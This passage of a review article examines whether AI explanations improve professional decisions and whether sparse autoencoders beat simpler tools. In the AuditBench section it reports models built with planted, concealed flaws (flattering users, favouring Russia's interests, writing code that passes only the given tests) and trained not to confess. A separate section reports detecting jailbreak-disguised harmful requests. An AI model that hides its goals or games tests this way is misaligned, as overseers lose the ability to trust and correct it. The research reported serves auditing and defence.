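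The different fraud rates in the two samples explain part of this. The first experiment reported the shares of frauds caught and good sales declined, so we can recalculate its accuracy for a sample with 15% fraud. Accuracy becomes 77% with only the details, almost exactly what the repeat found, and 78% to 81% with the explainers, a little below the repeat's 81% to 83%. At the real fraud rate, then, the first experiment would not have shown that analysts do best without the model.

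The score-only condition is the one that doesn't fit, with a recalculated accuracy of 72% against 82% in the repeat. Analysts with the score caught 25% of frauds in the first experiment and 49% in the repeat, a difference too large to attribute to chance if their decisions were independent. The explainers had looked helpful mainly because the baseline was so low. Nobody knows why it was low, because Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once and the analysts had already been through one experiment.

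### Scoring decisions in money

Suppose a shop's analysts review 1,000 purchases of £100 each, 100 of them fraudulent. A missed fraud costs the shop £300, and a wrongly declined sale costs £30. The shop compares two explainers.

| | Frauds missed | Good sales declined | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 40 | 20 | 94% | £12,600 |
| Explainer B | 10 | 90 | 90% | £5,700 |

Analysts make fewer mistakes with explainer A than with explainer B, but A costs the shop more than twice as much. Analysts using A miss 30 more frauds and decline 70 fewer good sales than those using B, so B is cheaper whenever a missed fraud costs more than about 2.3 times (70/30) as much as a lost sale.

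For the real retailer, Amarasinghe and colleagues set the cost of a missed fraud at three times the value of the sale, and the cost of a wrongly declined sale at 0.8 times its value. They assumed that half of the wrongly declined customers would pay another way, and that one in ten would never come back, losing the retailer future business worth three times the sale (0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8). A missed fraud was therefore 3.75 times as costly as a wrongly declined sale of the same value.

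With those costs counted, the score's advantage nearly disappears. The score raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2%, almost entirely because analysts declined fewer good sales, which is the less costly mistake. Lost revenue fell only from 9.5% to 8.9%, which could be chance. LIME had the highest accuracy of the seven conditions and the largest loss. Its differences from the other conditions could also be chance, but a manager who looked only at accuracy might pick the explainer that loses the most revenue.

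The costs were estimates based on past transactions and conversations with the analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues tried many other combinations, with a missed fraud costing from one to six times the sale. None produced a significant difference between conditions.

This doesn't show that the explainers fail to reduce lost revenue. At the real fraud rate, 500 transactions contain only about 75 frauds, and most of the lost revenue depends on how many of those the analysts miss. Even if every purchase had the same value, the 90% interval for the difference between two conditions would extend about two percentage points either way. SHAP's result, a loss 0.8 points higher than with the score alone, is therefore compatible with a saving of about one point, which a large retailer would want. Only an equivalence test with many more frauds could rule out a saving of that size. The simulated version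 by Martin and colleagues had the same problem. The evidence that SHAP and TreeInterpreter slow these analysts down is much stronger.

### Clinicians with and without explanations

Most recent experiments with professionals come from medicine. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 34 studies that measured the effect on clinical decisions. Of these, 23 reported better diagnoses and four found no significant change. This count overstates the evidence for explanations, because it includes comparisons between clinicians with no AI and clinicians with both a prediction and an explanation. In one of the successful studies, neurosurgical diagnostic accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI help that included SmoothGrad heatmaps, but the predictions alone may account for the entire improvement.

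Studies that add the explanation as a separate step usually find that the prediction helps a great deal and the explanation adds little. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw similar images from the training data with heatmaps. The last improvement was not significant. The clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's estimates, which were off by 9.4 days on average.

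The averages hide large differences between clinicians. Some of the ten did worse with explanations than with the estimate alone. Those who said the explanations had helped them tended to be the ones who improved, unlike the fraud analysts, whose confidence didn't indicate whether explanations had helped. But nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about the clinicians beforehand, including their age and experience, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't use these results to decide which staff should see explanations.

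An explanation can also be useful because it saves time. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), six ophthalmologists looked for early signs of diabetic eye disease in 60 photographs per condition. They were 61.1% accurate alone, 75.8% with the model's prediction and confidence, and 78.6% when boxes also marked the suspicious regions. The boxes did not significantly improve accuracy, but they cut the time per image from 15.9 to 11.7 seconds.

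The fraud explanations slowed the analysts down, perhaps because they added six features to read, whereas the boxes showed the ophthalmologists where to look. At least one analyst checked each feature against the transaction. The evidence that the boxes save time is limited because three of the six ophthalmologists were authors of the paper. The boxes also came from a network designed to be interpretable, so the time saved is not evidence for post-hoc heatmaps, which located the signs of disease much less precisely in the same paper.

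### A gain for radiologists

The clearest reported gain in accuracy comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and scans. One group worked alone. The other three received either a diagnosis from GPT-4, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

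Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). The list of five suggestions did not help significantly, and radiologists given it often accepted the top suggestion when it was wrong.

Some of the 7.2 points probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and on 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, a difference of one case in 20. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every format, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the difference was not significant. They point out that this check also removes cases where the AI's help mattered more. Radiologists still did better with the reasoning in a separate analysis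 that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness.

When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its justification were wrong, radiologists accepted 30.4% of the diagnoses with reasoning and 30.6% of those without. These figures, from Spitzer and colleagues' own experiment, give little support to their suggestion that the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's mistakes. GPT-4 also wrote the reasoning while working out its answer, so the experiment tested a different way of producing advice and can't show how SHAP or a heatmap would affect radiologists.

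Doctors in another experiment got no such benefit from a language model's explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the study, led by Orson Xu of Columbia University, of nearly 800 people on diagnosing skin disease with AI. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), primary care doctors' accuracy improved by 25.8% with a prediction alone and by 17.7% with a prediction and an explanation in words, a difference that was not significant. The explanations did make the doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

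Lay participants in the same study followed the AI more readily than the doctors and were much easier to mislead. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6% with the prediction alone and by 21.1% with the explanation. Testing these explanations only on lay people would have exaggerated their danger to doctors. The comparison isn't exact, though. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* explains that lay participants only had to decide whether a mole was cancerous, while doctors had to list possible diagnoses.

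### When experts disagree about the right answer

The retailer eventually learned which purchases were fraudulent, but much professional work can only be judged against another expert's opinion, and the choice of expert can determine the result. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) studied eight professionals who mark brief disturbances in recordings of patients' sleep. The professionals agreed with one another little more than they would have by chance.

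Kraft and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a scorer finds most of the true disturbances and marks few false ones. The scorers' F1 against the hospital's labels rose from 0.42 when they worked alone to 0.56 when they revised their work with the AI's suggestions. Their F1 against a consensus built mainly from their own unaided work was 0.57 both times. Each standard favours one side, since the AI was trained on the hospital's labels and the scorers helped create the consensus. The AI moved the scorers towards the hospital's way of marking, but whether that is an improvement is a medical question.

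This experiment did include a post-hoc explainer, DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activity on an input with its activity on a reference. Kraft and colleagues report that scorers revising their work did 30% better when the AI's suggestions came with DeepLIFT scores and confidence levels than when they saw suggestions alone. The 30% is measured relative to the AI's own performance. The scorers' F1 was 13% higher with the explanations (0.59 versus 0.52), and the rest of the 30% arises because the AI did worse on the recording used with explanations.

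Even the 13% difference may not be due to DeepLIFT. Each condition used a different patient's recording, so one recording may have been easier to score, and the confidence levels alone could have helped. When scorers had the AI's help from the start, their results were slightly worse with the explanations than without them (0.54 against 0.58). Seven of the eight scorers were still willing to adopt the system with few or no changes.

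Some researchers measure only whether professionals accept the advice, but greater acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is right. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports that 63 surgeons and physicians were more inclined to accept recommendations about blood products when these came with a clinical explanation than with SHAP scores or no explanation.

### What professionals reveal, and at what price

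The fraud analysts already had the transaction's full history and years of practice, so an explanation had to add something to both. Simplified tasks leave out this information and experience, along with options such as escalation, and they rarely account for the time a decision takes. Forward simulation could not have shown that SHAP would slow a fraud team by 16 seconds a case.

Professionals can also describe how they worked. In the study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, one fraud analyst used the explanations as pointers to parts of the data, another ignored them once they stopped making sense, and the third read and double-checked them. An average over three people who behave so differently is a weak basis for predicting how a fourth would behave. The study had 500 decisions per condition, which is a good sample of transactions, but only three analysts were available for the job.

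The order of the conditions is another weakness. In both fraud experiments the analysts saw the details first, then the score, then the explanations, so practice could account for some of the changes. In the repeat, SHAP came first among the explanations and the placebos came last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that by then the analysts had learned to ignore the explanations, which would have made the placebos look quicker to use than they were. The analysts also received no feedback during the experiment, although their managers regularly give them feedback in their normal work.

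Larger experiments are hard to organise. Kraft and colleagues paid each scorer €300 and still struggled to recruit, because many experts feared that AI would take their jobs or did not want to make their knowledge public. Spitzer and colleagues reached 101 radiologists by giving them published cases instead of their own patients, which made the task less like their work.

Results from one workplace may also depend on its software. The fraud analysts saw the explanation as an extra panel on an already crowded page, and one suggested putting all the important information in a single window. The same SHAP scores might have saved time if the software had used them to choose which details to display first.

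The model may be out of date by the time results appear. The fraud transactions dated from the autumn of 2019, and the repeat appeared in 2022. Spitzer and colleagues published their GPT-4 results in April 2026, when much stronger models were available. A company that has since replaced its model can probably still rely on the finding that six extra lines take time to read. It has less reason to rely on the accuracy findings, because those depend on which mistakes the model makes and whether its explanations reveal them.

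## Benchmarks of explanation tools for language models against simpler tools

Experiments with professionals compare decisions made with and without an explanation. Researchers who build tools for reading a language model's internals often use a harder test, in which they compare the tool's score with that of a simpler method on the same task. They have tested the sparse autoencoder, with its list of labelled features, more than any other tool. An autoencoder can do some tasks by itself, so these tests need no human participants.

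### Detecting a concept and steering a model

Suppose a bank runs its customer-service chatbot on a language model and wants to know which messages are complaints, a task called detection. With a sparse autoencoder, the bank looks for a feature that is active on complaints and flags the messages that activate it, or trains a small classifier on several such features. The bank could also use the autoencoder for steering, which means changing what the model writes. To make the chatbot more apologetic, it could hold an "apology" feature at a high value while the model writes.

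The simplest alternative is to prompt a language model, either asking it whether a message is a complaint or telling it to apologise. A linear probe learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in the model's internal activity. A difference of means also needs labelled examples, but it only averages the activity for each group and subtracts one average from the other. If the activity consisted of two numbers, and complaints averaged (5, 2) while other messages averaged (1, 2), the difference would be (4, 0). To detect complaints, the bank would multiply each message's two numbers by 4 and 0 respectively and add the results. To steer the model towards complaining, it would add a multiple of (4, 0) to the activity.

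An autoencoder computes its features from the same activity that a probe reads, so an ideal learner with enough examples could gain nothing from those features, by the same argument as Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1. The features might still help a learner with few or faulty examples, because a feature that already matches the concept leaves less to learn.

### Detection on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested that possibility on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained classifiers on the internal activity of Google's open model Gemma-2-9B. They did this under ordinary conditions and also with as few as two training examples, classes of very unequal size, up to half the labels flipped, or test texts that differed from the training texts.

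Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who tries five standard methods, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. They then added autoencoder classifiers to the options and checked whether the score on new data rose. With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. With few examples or unequal classes, the average did not improve either. In the other two conditions, validation data would have misled the practitioner, so the researchers compared autoencoders directly with a linear probe, which did better on average.

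In one failure, the classifier for sentences that mentioned a living room was a single feature labelled "mentions of living rooms". Its AUC was 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on altered ones, which included French translations. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all, and someone who trusted the label would not have expected this.

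The result also depended on how much effort Kantamneni and colleagues put into the competing methods. Autoencoder classifiers won on 2.2% of datasets when every method used the activity at the last word of the text. When the autoencoder could use the whole text, it won on 19.6% of a sample of 60 datasets. That fell to 8.7% once the competing methods also had a good way to use the whole text.

### AxBench

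*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering. The 500 concepts for each test came from the published labels of autoencoder features, so the autoencoder had a feature labeled with each one. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained the concept, and each method that needed examples got 144 per concept.

For steering, a language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the user's instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

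3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any of the three ratings is zero, the score is zero, as it is for a reply that praises the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question.

| Tool | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
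| Autoencoder feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Most of the autoencoder's deficit in detection came from its labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked whichever feature best separated the training examples, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They note that automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas. The texts may also have made detection too easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

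The tools ranked differently for detection and steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the autoencoder, so a direction that separates two sets of texts doesn't necessarily change how a model writes.

### Google DeepMind and harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task that a company might need done, detecting when users ask a chatbot for help with something harmful. They disguised some requests with jailbreaks, wording meant to bypass a model's refusals. The final test used different datasets and jailbreaks from the training set. They expected a few autoencoder features to generalize to the new data better than a linear probe, which can rely on accidental patterns.

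The linear probe did better than the autoencoder's features, with an AUC above 0.999 even on the new disguises. Single features did much worse, and classifiers with up to 50 features did nearly perfectly on familiar kinds of request but less well on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder's version of the activity lacked some of the relevant information. A probe trained on that version scored about 0.002 lower on familiar requests and 0.048 lower on new ones.

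Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the poor result was due to the approach itself or to the limits of current autoencoders. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would do poorly. Or it may be such a combination, and the autoencoder failed to learn the simpler concepts. The team considered the result weak evidence by itself, but together with other failures it led them to give autoencoder research a lower priority.

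The autoencoder did help the team clean the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and similar clues before training any classifier, so the linear probe's score depends partly on the autoencoder.

### What a lost benchmark shows

An autoencoder's explanation can still carry information when another tool does better on the task. A feature that detects a concept with an AUC of 0.917 is far better than guessing, and a bank with no other tool would gain a lot from it. The gain is about zero or negative for a bank that can already use a prompt. These benchmarks compare against the best simple tool, which is a stricter baseline than the no-explanation baseline in most experiments with people.

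Probes need labelled examples, but prompts and autoencoders, whose features come ready-made, do not. In AxBench, the fair comparison without examples is therefore between the prompt, which scored 0.929, and the autoencoder, which scored 0.695. A lack of labelled examples is a reason to choose the autoencoder only when nobody can name the concept, because then nobody can write the prompt.

A tool with a lower average may also do better on the cases that matter. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset for judging grammaticality. Three language models, by majority vote, judged 25% of a sample of the labels wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was right considerably more often than the linear probe, probably because the probe had learned from the faulty labels. Over all sentences,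 the two were about equally accurate.

### Newer autoencoders

The case against steering with autoencoders has weakened since 2025. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had attached to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches between features and tags from a forum and steered Gemma-2-9B with those features. On several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, did in Wu and colleagues' tests, but prompts still did better.

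However, Jørgensen and Hansen tested concepts for which they had already found a good feature. A bank that wants apologetic replies can't choose its concept that way, and the autoencoder may have no good feature for apologies. Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that bad labels had hidden some good features, which helps a researcher who can choose the concept.

Researchers still use the 113 datasets to compare autoencoders with one another. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that one autoencoder classified 76.5% of examples correctly with a single feature and 81.0% with five. These figures can rank autoencoders, but a bank would also need a linear probe's score on the same model.

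An autoencoder's accuracy in reproducing a model's activity is a poor substitute for these tests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew which features an autoencoder should recover. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), which proposes another way to learn features, accordingly evaluates steering separately from reconstruction.

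### Finding a planted flaw

Newer benchmarks come closer to an auditor's work. Researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, then count how often an investigator finds it with and without a tool. An early example is *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), in which researchers tried to extract a secret, such as the user's gender, from models trained to keep it, both by prompting the models and by reading their internal activity.

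For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours included flattering users and subtly favouring Russia's interests. All the models were trained not to confess. The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could question the target at length, whereas the auditor in Guo and colleagues' toxicity test saw one continuation. The investigator made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right. Each combination of model and tool got 16 runs.

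| The investigator's tools | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and many text fragments for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and many replies whose opening words the investigator's side supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Another language model wrote the text fragments and opening words, so these two tools needed no access to the target's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. They helped most on a model sceptical of AI regulation, where the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with an autoencoder and 15 of 16 with the opening-words tool. Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case out of many, so the autoencoder's gain may be exaggerated.

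The investigator sometimes failed to use a good clue from the autoencoder. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A better investigator might do more with the same tool. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the flaw. On the hardest type of model, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 points.

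Planted flaws may be easier to detect than natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the function's inputs apparently caused the mistake, which occurred only once in 30 attempts after the researchers changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

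They built a prediction task from thousands of such experiments. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. It could also consult a sparse autoencoder or one of two newer tools that describe internal activity in sentences. None of the three tools improved its predictions. Two other language models in the same role did no better with the tools, and an overnight search for better instructions and settings did not help.

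Karvonen and colleagues found a likely reason in the tools' output, which usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. For one of the sentence-writing tools, only 0.6% of the edits that mattered produced an explicit statement that one caused the other. An investigator looking for a planted flaw can search for a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation, but the cause of a natural flaw is already in the prompt, among many other possible causes.

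Anyone who can run the model could try the edit, so the task is a proxy for questions that no experiment can settle, such as whether a model suspected that it was being tested. The highest attainable score is also unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. The experiment therefore measures a gain of zero, but not how far the scores fall below the highest attainable score.

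### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the early benchmarks tested autoencoders on the wrong tasks. In detection and steering, someone names the concept first, and there are many good ways to detect or steer a named concept. An autoencoder is more useful for finding concepts that nobody has named yet, because it supplies a long list of candidates for a researcher to sort through.

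Their main evidence comes from a study of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older topic-finding methods, and human raters found them more helpful. An unreliable feature does less harm here than in detection, because the researcher can check each hypothesis against the headlines and then discard the autoencoder.

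Anthropic researchers gave a model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and found that a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. The model had apparently planned its rhyme, and the researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model's activity.

Peng and colleagues' distinction explains the results up to 2025 quite well, but AuditBench is hard to reconcile with it. The investigator in AuditBench doesn't know the flaw, so the task is discovery, yet autoencoders barely helped. One difference is that the headline researchers could sort the features using click counts, and Smith and colleagues could sort theirs by how well they separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The investigator had only a list of features active on 50 general prompts, with nothing to indicate which were suspicious. Autoencoders may therefore suit discovery mainly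 when the user has an outcome to compare the features with.

### Can discovery be scored?

A researcher can compare explanation tools by counting the hypotheses that hold up on new data, or the planted flaws that an investigator finds. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared hypotheses about how one language model's responses differ from others', and measured the share of responses to which at least one hypothesis applied uniquely. Hypotheses from autoencoders covered more responses than those from language models alone when comparing several models, but about the same or slightly fewer when comparing two.

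Choosing a fair baseline is harder, because a discovery looks easy once someone has made it. Kantamneni and colleagues used an autoencoder to find that, in a dataset of human and AI writing, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They then showed that a linear probe could have revealed the same pattern, since it responded most strongly to punctuation, but by then they knew what to look for. A fair test would compare what two teams find in the same amount of time, one using the autoencoder and the other the probe, with neither told the answer.

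It is also worth comparing explanation tools with a language model's unaided guesses. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which one of the sentence-writing tools had suggested why a model behaved oddly. In one, a model answered English prompts in Russian because some of its training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Claude Opus could guess the cause in every case from a description of the behaviour. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier, but a tool adds little if a language model can guess its discoveries without it.

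### Should concrete tasks decide?

By late 2025, the Google DeepMind team had made these lessons a general policy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) recommends working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for those problems and give a clear result. It also advises trying simple methods such as prompting and probing first, and designing new methods only when those have failed.

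The argument for the policy is that people can easily fool themselves about explanations. A feature with a plausible label seems to be understood, and only a test shows that it does not respond to French text. Smith and colleagues add that if autoencoders will eventually make ambitious things possible, they should already make something new possible.

Critics dispute that last step. A comment on Nanda's post argues that nobody could have predicted how the most important breakthroughs would prove useful, citing Newton and Darwin. These examples are somewhat selective, since people remember the research that succeeded without an obvious use at first and forget the rest, but they still show that early usefulness is an unreliable guide to later importance. Kantamneni and Engels take a middle position in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. They consider it reasonable to keep working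 on more ambitious autoencoders, as long as nobody mistakes this for evidence that the current ones are great.

Proxy tasks may also distort research. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports Nanda's approach, warns that the harder researchers optimise for a proxy, the less it may reflect the problem it stands for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when a field measures both understanding and performance, performance crowds out understanding.

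Claims about how a model works can still be tested, even when they have no immediate practical use. For example, researchers can test the claim that a model plans its rhymes by interfering with the plan and checking whether the result matches what the claim predicts. A research funder could reasonably support such work even if simpler tools beat autoencoders at every detection task. But the bank needs to find customer complaints, so it should use a prompt if the prompt finds more of them.

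## Designing for one task when no explainer fits

When no available explainer helps with a task, a team can build something for that task alone. The best-tested example comes from scientific peer review, where editors have to find suitable reviewers for each submitted paper.

### Matching documents

Software usually ranks the candidate reviewers for a submission by affinity score, which measures how closely a reviewer's publications resemble the submission, and an editor chooses from the top of the list. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of people who had chosen reviewers for language-processing conferences, in which 20% found the scores of little or no use. Kim and colleagues looked for more helpful information to show alongside the scores.

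Experiments with editors are slow and expensive, so the researchers designed a simplified task for lay participants. Each participant read a short summary of a news story and had three minutes to decide which of three articles it came from. Four easy questions used articles on different topics, and 12 hard ones used articles on the same topic that differed only in details. When a summary fitted more than one article, the researchers added a detail that only the right article contained. The article with the highest affinity score was the right one in every easy question but in only a third of the hard ones, which is no better than guessing.

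The researchers then designed highlights for this task, computed as follows:

1. Take one sentence of the summary and measure its similarity to every sentence of an article.
2. Keep the three most similar article sentences.
3. Highlight them in a colour reserved for that summary sentence, with a darker shade for greater similarity.
4. Within those sentences, use the darkest shade for phrases that also appear word for word in the summary.
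5. Repeat for the other summary sentences and the other articles.

One version, Co-occurrence, measures similarity by shared wording. The other, Semantic, compares a language model's numerical representations of the sentences, so it can also match paraphrases.

Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 275 people to five groups and analysed responses from the 271 who passed the attention checks. The control group saw only the affinity scores. The other four groups also saw highlights, each from a different method. SHAP highlighted the words that had raised or lowered the affinity score, and BERTSum, a summarizer, highlighted an article's three key sentences. The other two groups saw highlights from the two new methods.

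| Highlights | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
| SHAP | 35.2% |
| BERTSum | 36.7% |
| Semantic | 58.6% |

All these differences from the control group were significant, and Co-occurrence also raised accuracy significantly. Participants with Semantic highlights also answered hard questions faster, taking 32.9 seconds per question compared with 41.7 for the control group. The SHAP and BERTSum results show that highlighting text does not help by itself, so the gain must have come from what the new methods highlighted.

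SHAP probably did harm because it faithfully explained a score that was useless on these questions. In one question, the detail that identified the right article was that volcanic flows had raised river levels. Both new methods highlighted this detail clearly, but neither SHAP nor BERTSum did.

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) reports that participants who were shown standard explanations were more confident but less accurate. The loss of accuracy is well supported, but the experiment did not measure confidence. When asked at the end, most people in every group said the highlights had been helpful. This shows that participants given standard explanations misjudged the highlights, but not that they felt surer of their answers than the control group did.

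### Is it an explanation?

Chen and Talwalkar, who both worked on the experiment, write that the winning method, Semantic, is "not a model explanation approach". It compares two documents without using the model that produced the affinity scores, so its highlights would stay the same if the organisers replaced that model.

This doesn't matter to the editor, because the correct answer is a fact about the documents. The highlights add no information, since the full articles are already on the screen, but they help the editor find the answer in three minutes, which is too little time for most people to compare three articles carefully. An auditor who wanted to know whether the matching model favoured reviewers from famous universities would learn nothing from the highlights, and a company could not use them to meet a legal duty to explain its model's decisions.

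A team that stops trying to explain its model should also consider improving it. The team could add up the similarities behind the highlights to give each article a new score. If the top-scoring article were correct more than 58.6% of the time, the software alone would beat people with highlights. The experiment did not include this comparison.

### Features that could change the decision

A refused loan applicant needs to know something about the model, so a method designed for recourse has to query it. American law requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons, and the consumer finance regulator recommends listing no more than four. Many lenders list the features with the largest SHAP or LIME scores. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) proposes listing the features that could change the decision instead.

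A feature's responsiveness score is the share of feasible changes to it that would lead to approval:

μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = approval | a ∈ Aⱼ(x) )

Here x is the applicant's data, f is the model, and Aⱼ(x) is the set of feasible changes to feature j. Someone has to specify which changes are feasible. For example, nobody can become younger, and a count of late payments must be a whole number. Changing one feature can also change others, since an applicant who waits for her bank account to become two years older will also be two years older.

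The applicant in the invented lending model earns £30,000, owes £5,000 and scores −1, one point short of approval. Suppose she could raise her income in steps of £5,000 up to £50,000, or pay off her debt in steps of £1,000.

| Feature | Feasible values | Resulting scores | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £35,000, £40,000, £45,000, £50,000 | −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 3/4 |
| Debt | £4,000, £3,000, £2,000, £1,000, £0 | −0.8, −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0 | 1/5 |

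Her age gets a score of zero because she can't choose to change it. A notice based on these scores would list income and debt, while one based on SHAP would list age and income tied at the top.

Responsiveness does not measure how easy a change is. If the lender allowed for incomes up to £100,000, the score for income would rise from 75% to 93%, although earning more would be no easier for her. The ranking therefore depends partly on limits the lender chooses.

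Sometimes an applicant can't make any change that would lead to approval. Cheon and colleagues give the example of a model that approves only people under 60 with savings of at least 60,000, who make up a quarter of the applicants. For someone over 60 with smaller savings, the SHAP scores are −0.125 for age and −0.125 for savings, because either fact alone is enough for a refusal. A notice that mentioned savings would encourage this person to save more, even though they would still be refused. Unlike the SHAP scores, the responsiveness scores for age and savings are both zero.

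### How often the usual reasons are useless

Cheon and colleagues calculated how often this happens on three public lending datasets. They listed up to four features for each refused applicant and checked whether changing any one feature within the feasible limits could lead to approval. These are the results for logistic regression models.

| Dataset | Refused applicants whom some single-feature change would help | SHAP lists with no useful feature | LIME lists with no useful feature |
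|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans | 41.0% | 77.3% | 92.7% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 100.0% | 91.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 46.8% | 65.5% |

Part of this failure is unavoidable. On the home equity data, 59% of refused applicants had to change at least two features together or could not get approval at all, so no list of single features could have helped them. Among the 41% whom a single change would help, SHAP listed a useful feature for 55%. That share was 73% on Give Me Some Credit and zero on the German data. Removing features that nobody can change, such as age, improved SHAP's lists, but 33% to 70% of them still contained nothing useful.

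Every feature on the lists based on responsiveness was useful by definition, because the method leaves out any feature with a score of zero. It gives no list to applicants whom no single change would help. Cheon and colleagues suggest warning those who need to change several features together. When no change would work, they suggest withholding the explanation and notifying the developers or a regulator. It would be fairer to tell the applicant as well, so that she can try another lender.

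A list of useful features may still mislead, because it doesn't give amounts. In a more detailed version of the Give Me Some Credit data, one applicant was using 99% of her available credit. She would get the loan if she cut this to 66%, but not if she cut it to 55%. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only change in income that would lead to approval was a drop of at least 581. Fewer than 7% of SHAP and LIME lists contained a feature that worked in the expected direction and kept working beyond some threshold.

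A counterfactual with feasible changes would show the applicant exactly how much to change, so it may suit her better than any list of features. Responsiveness scores are most useful to a lender who has to send a list of reasons. No applicants took part in the study, so it doesn't show how many people would act on a better list and get a loan.

### Designs that teach or converse

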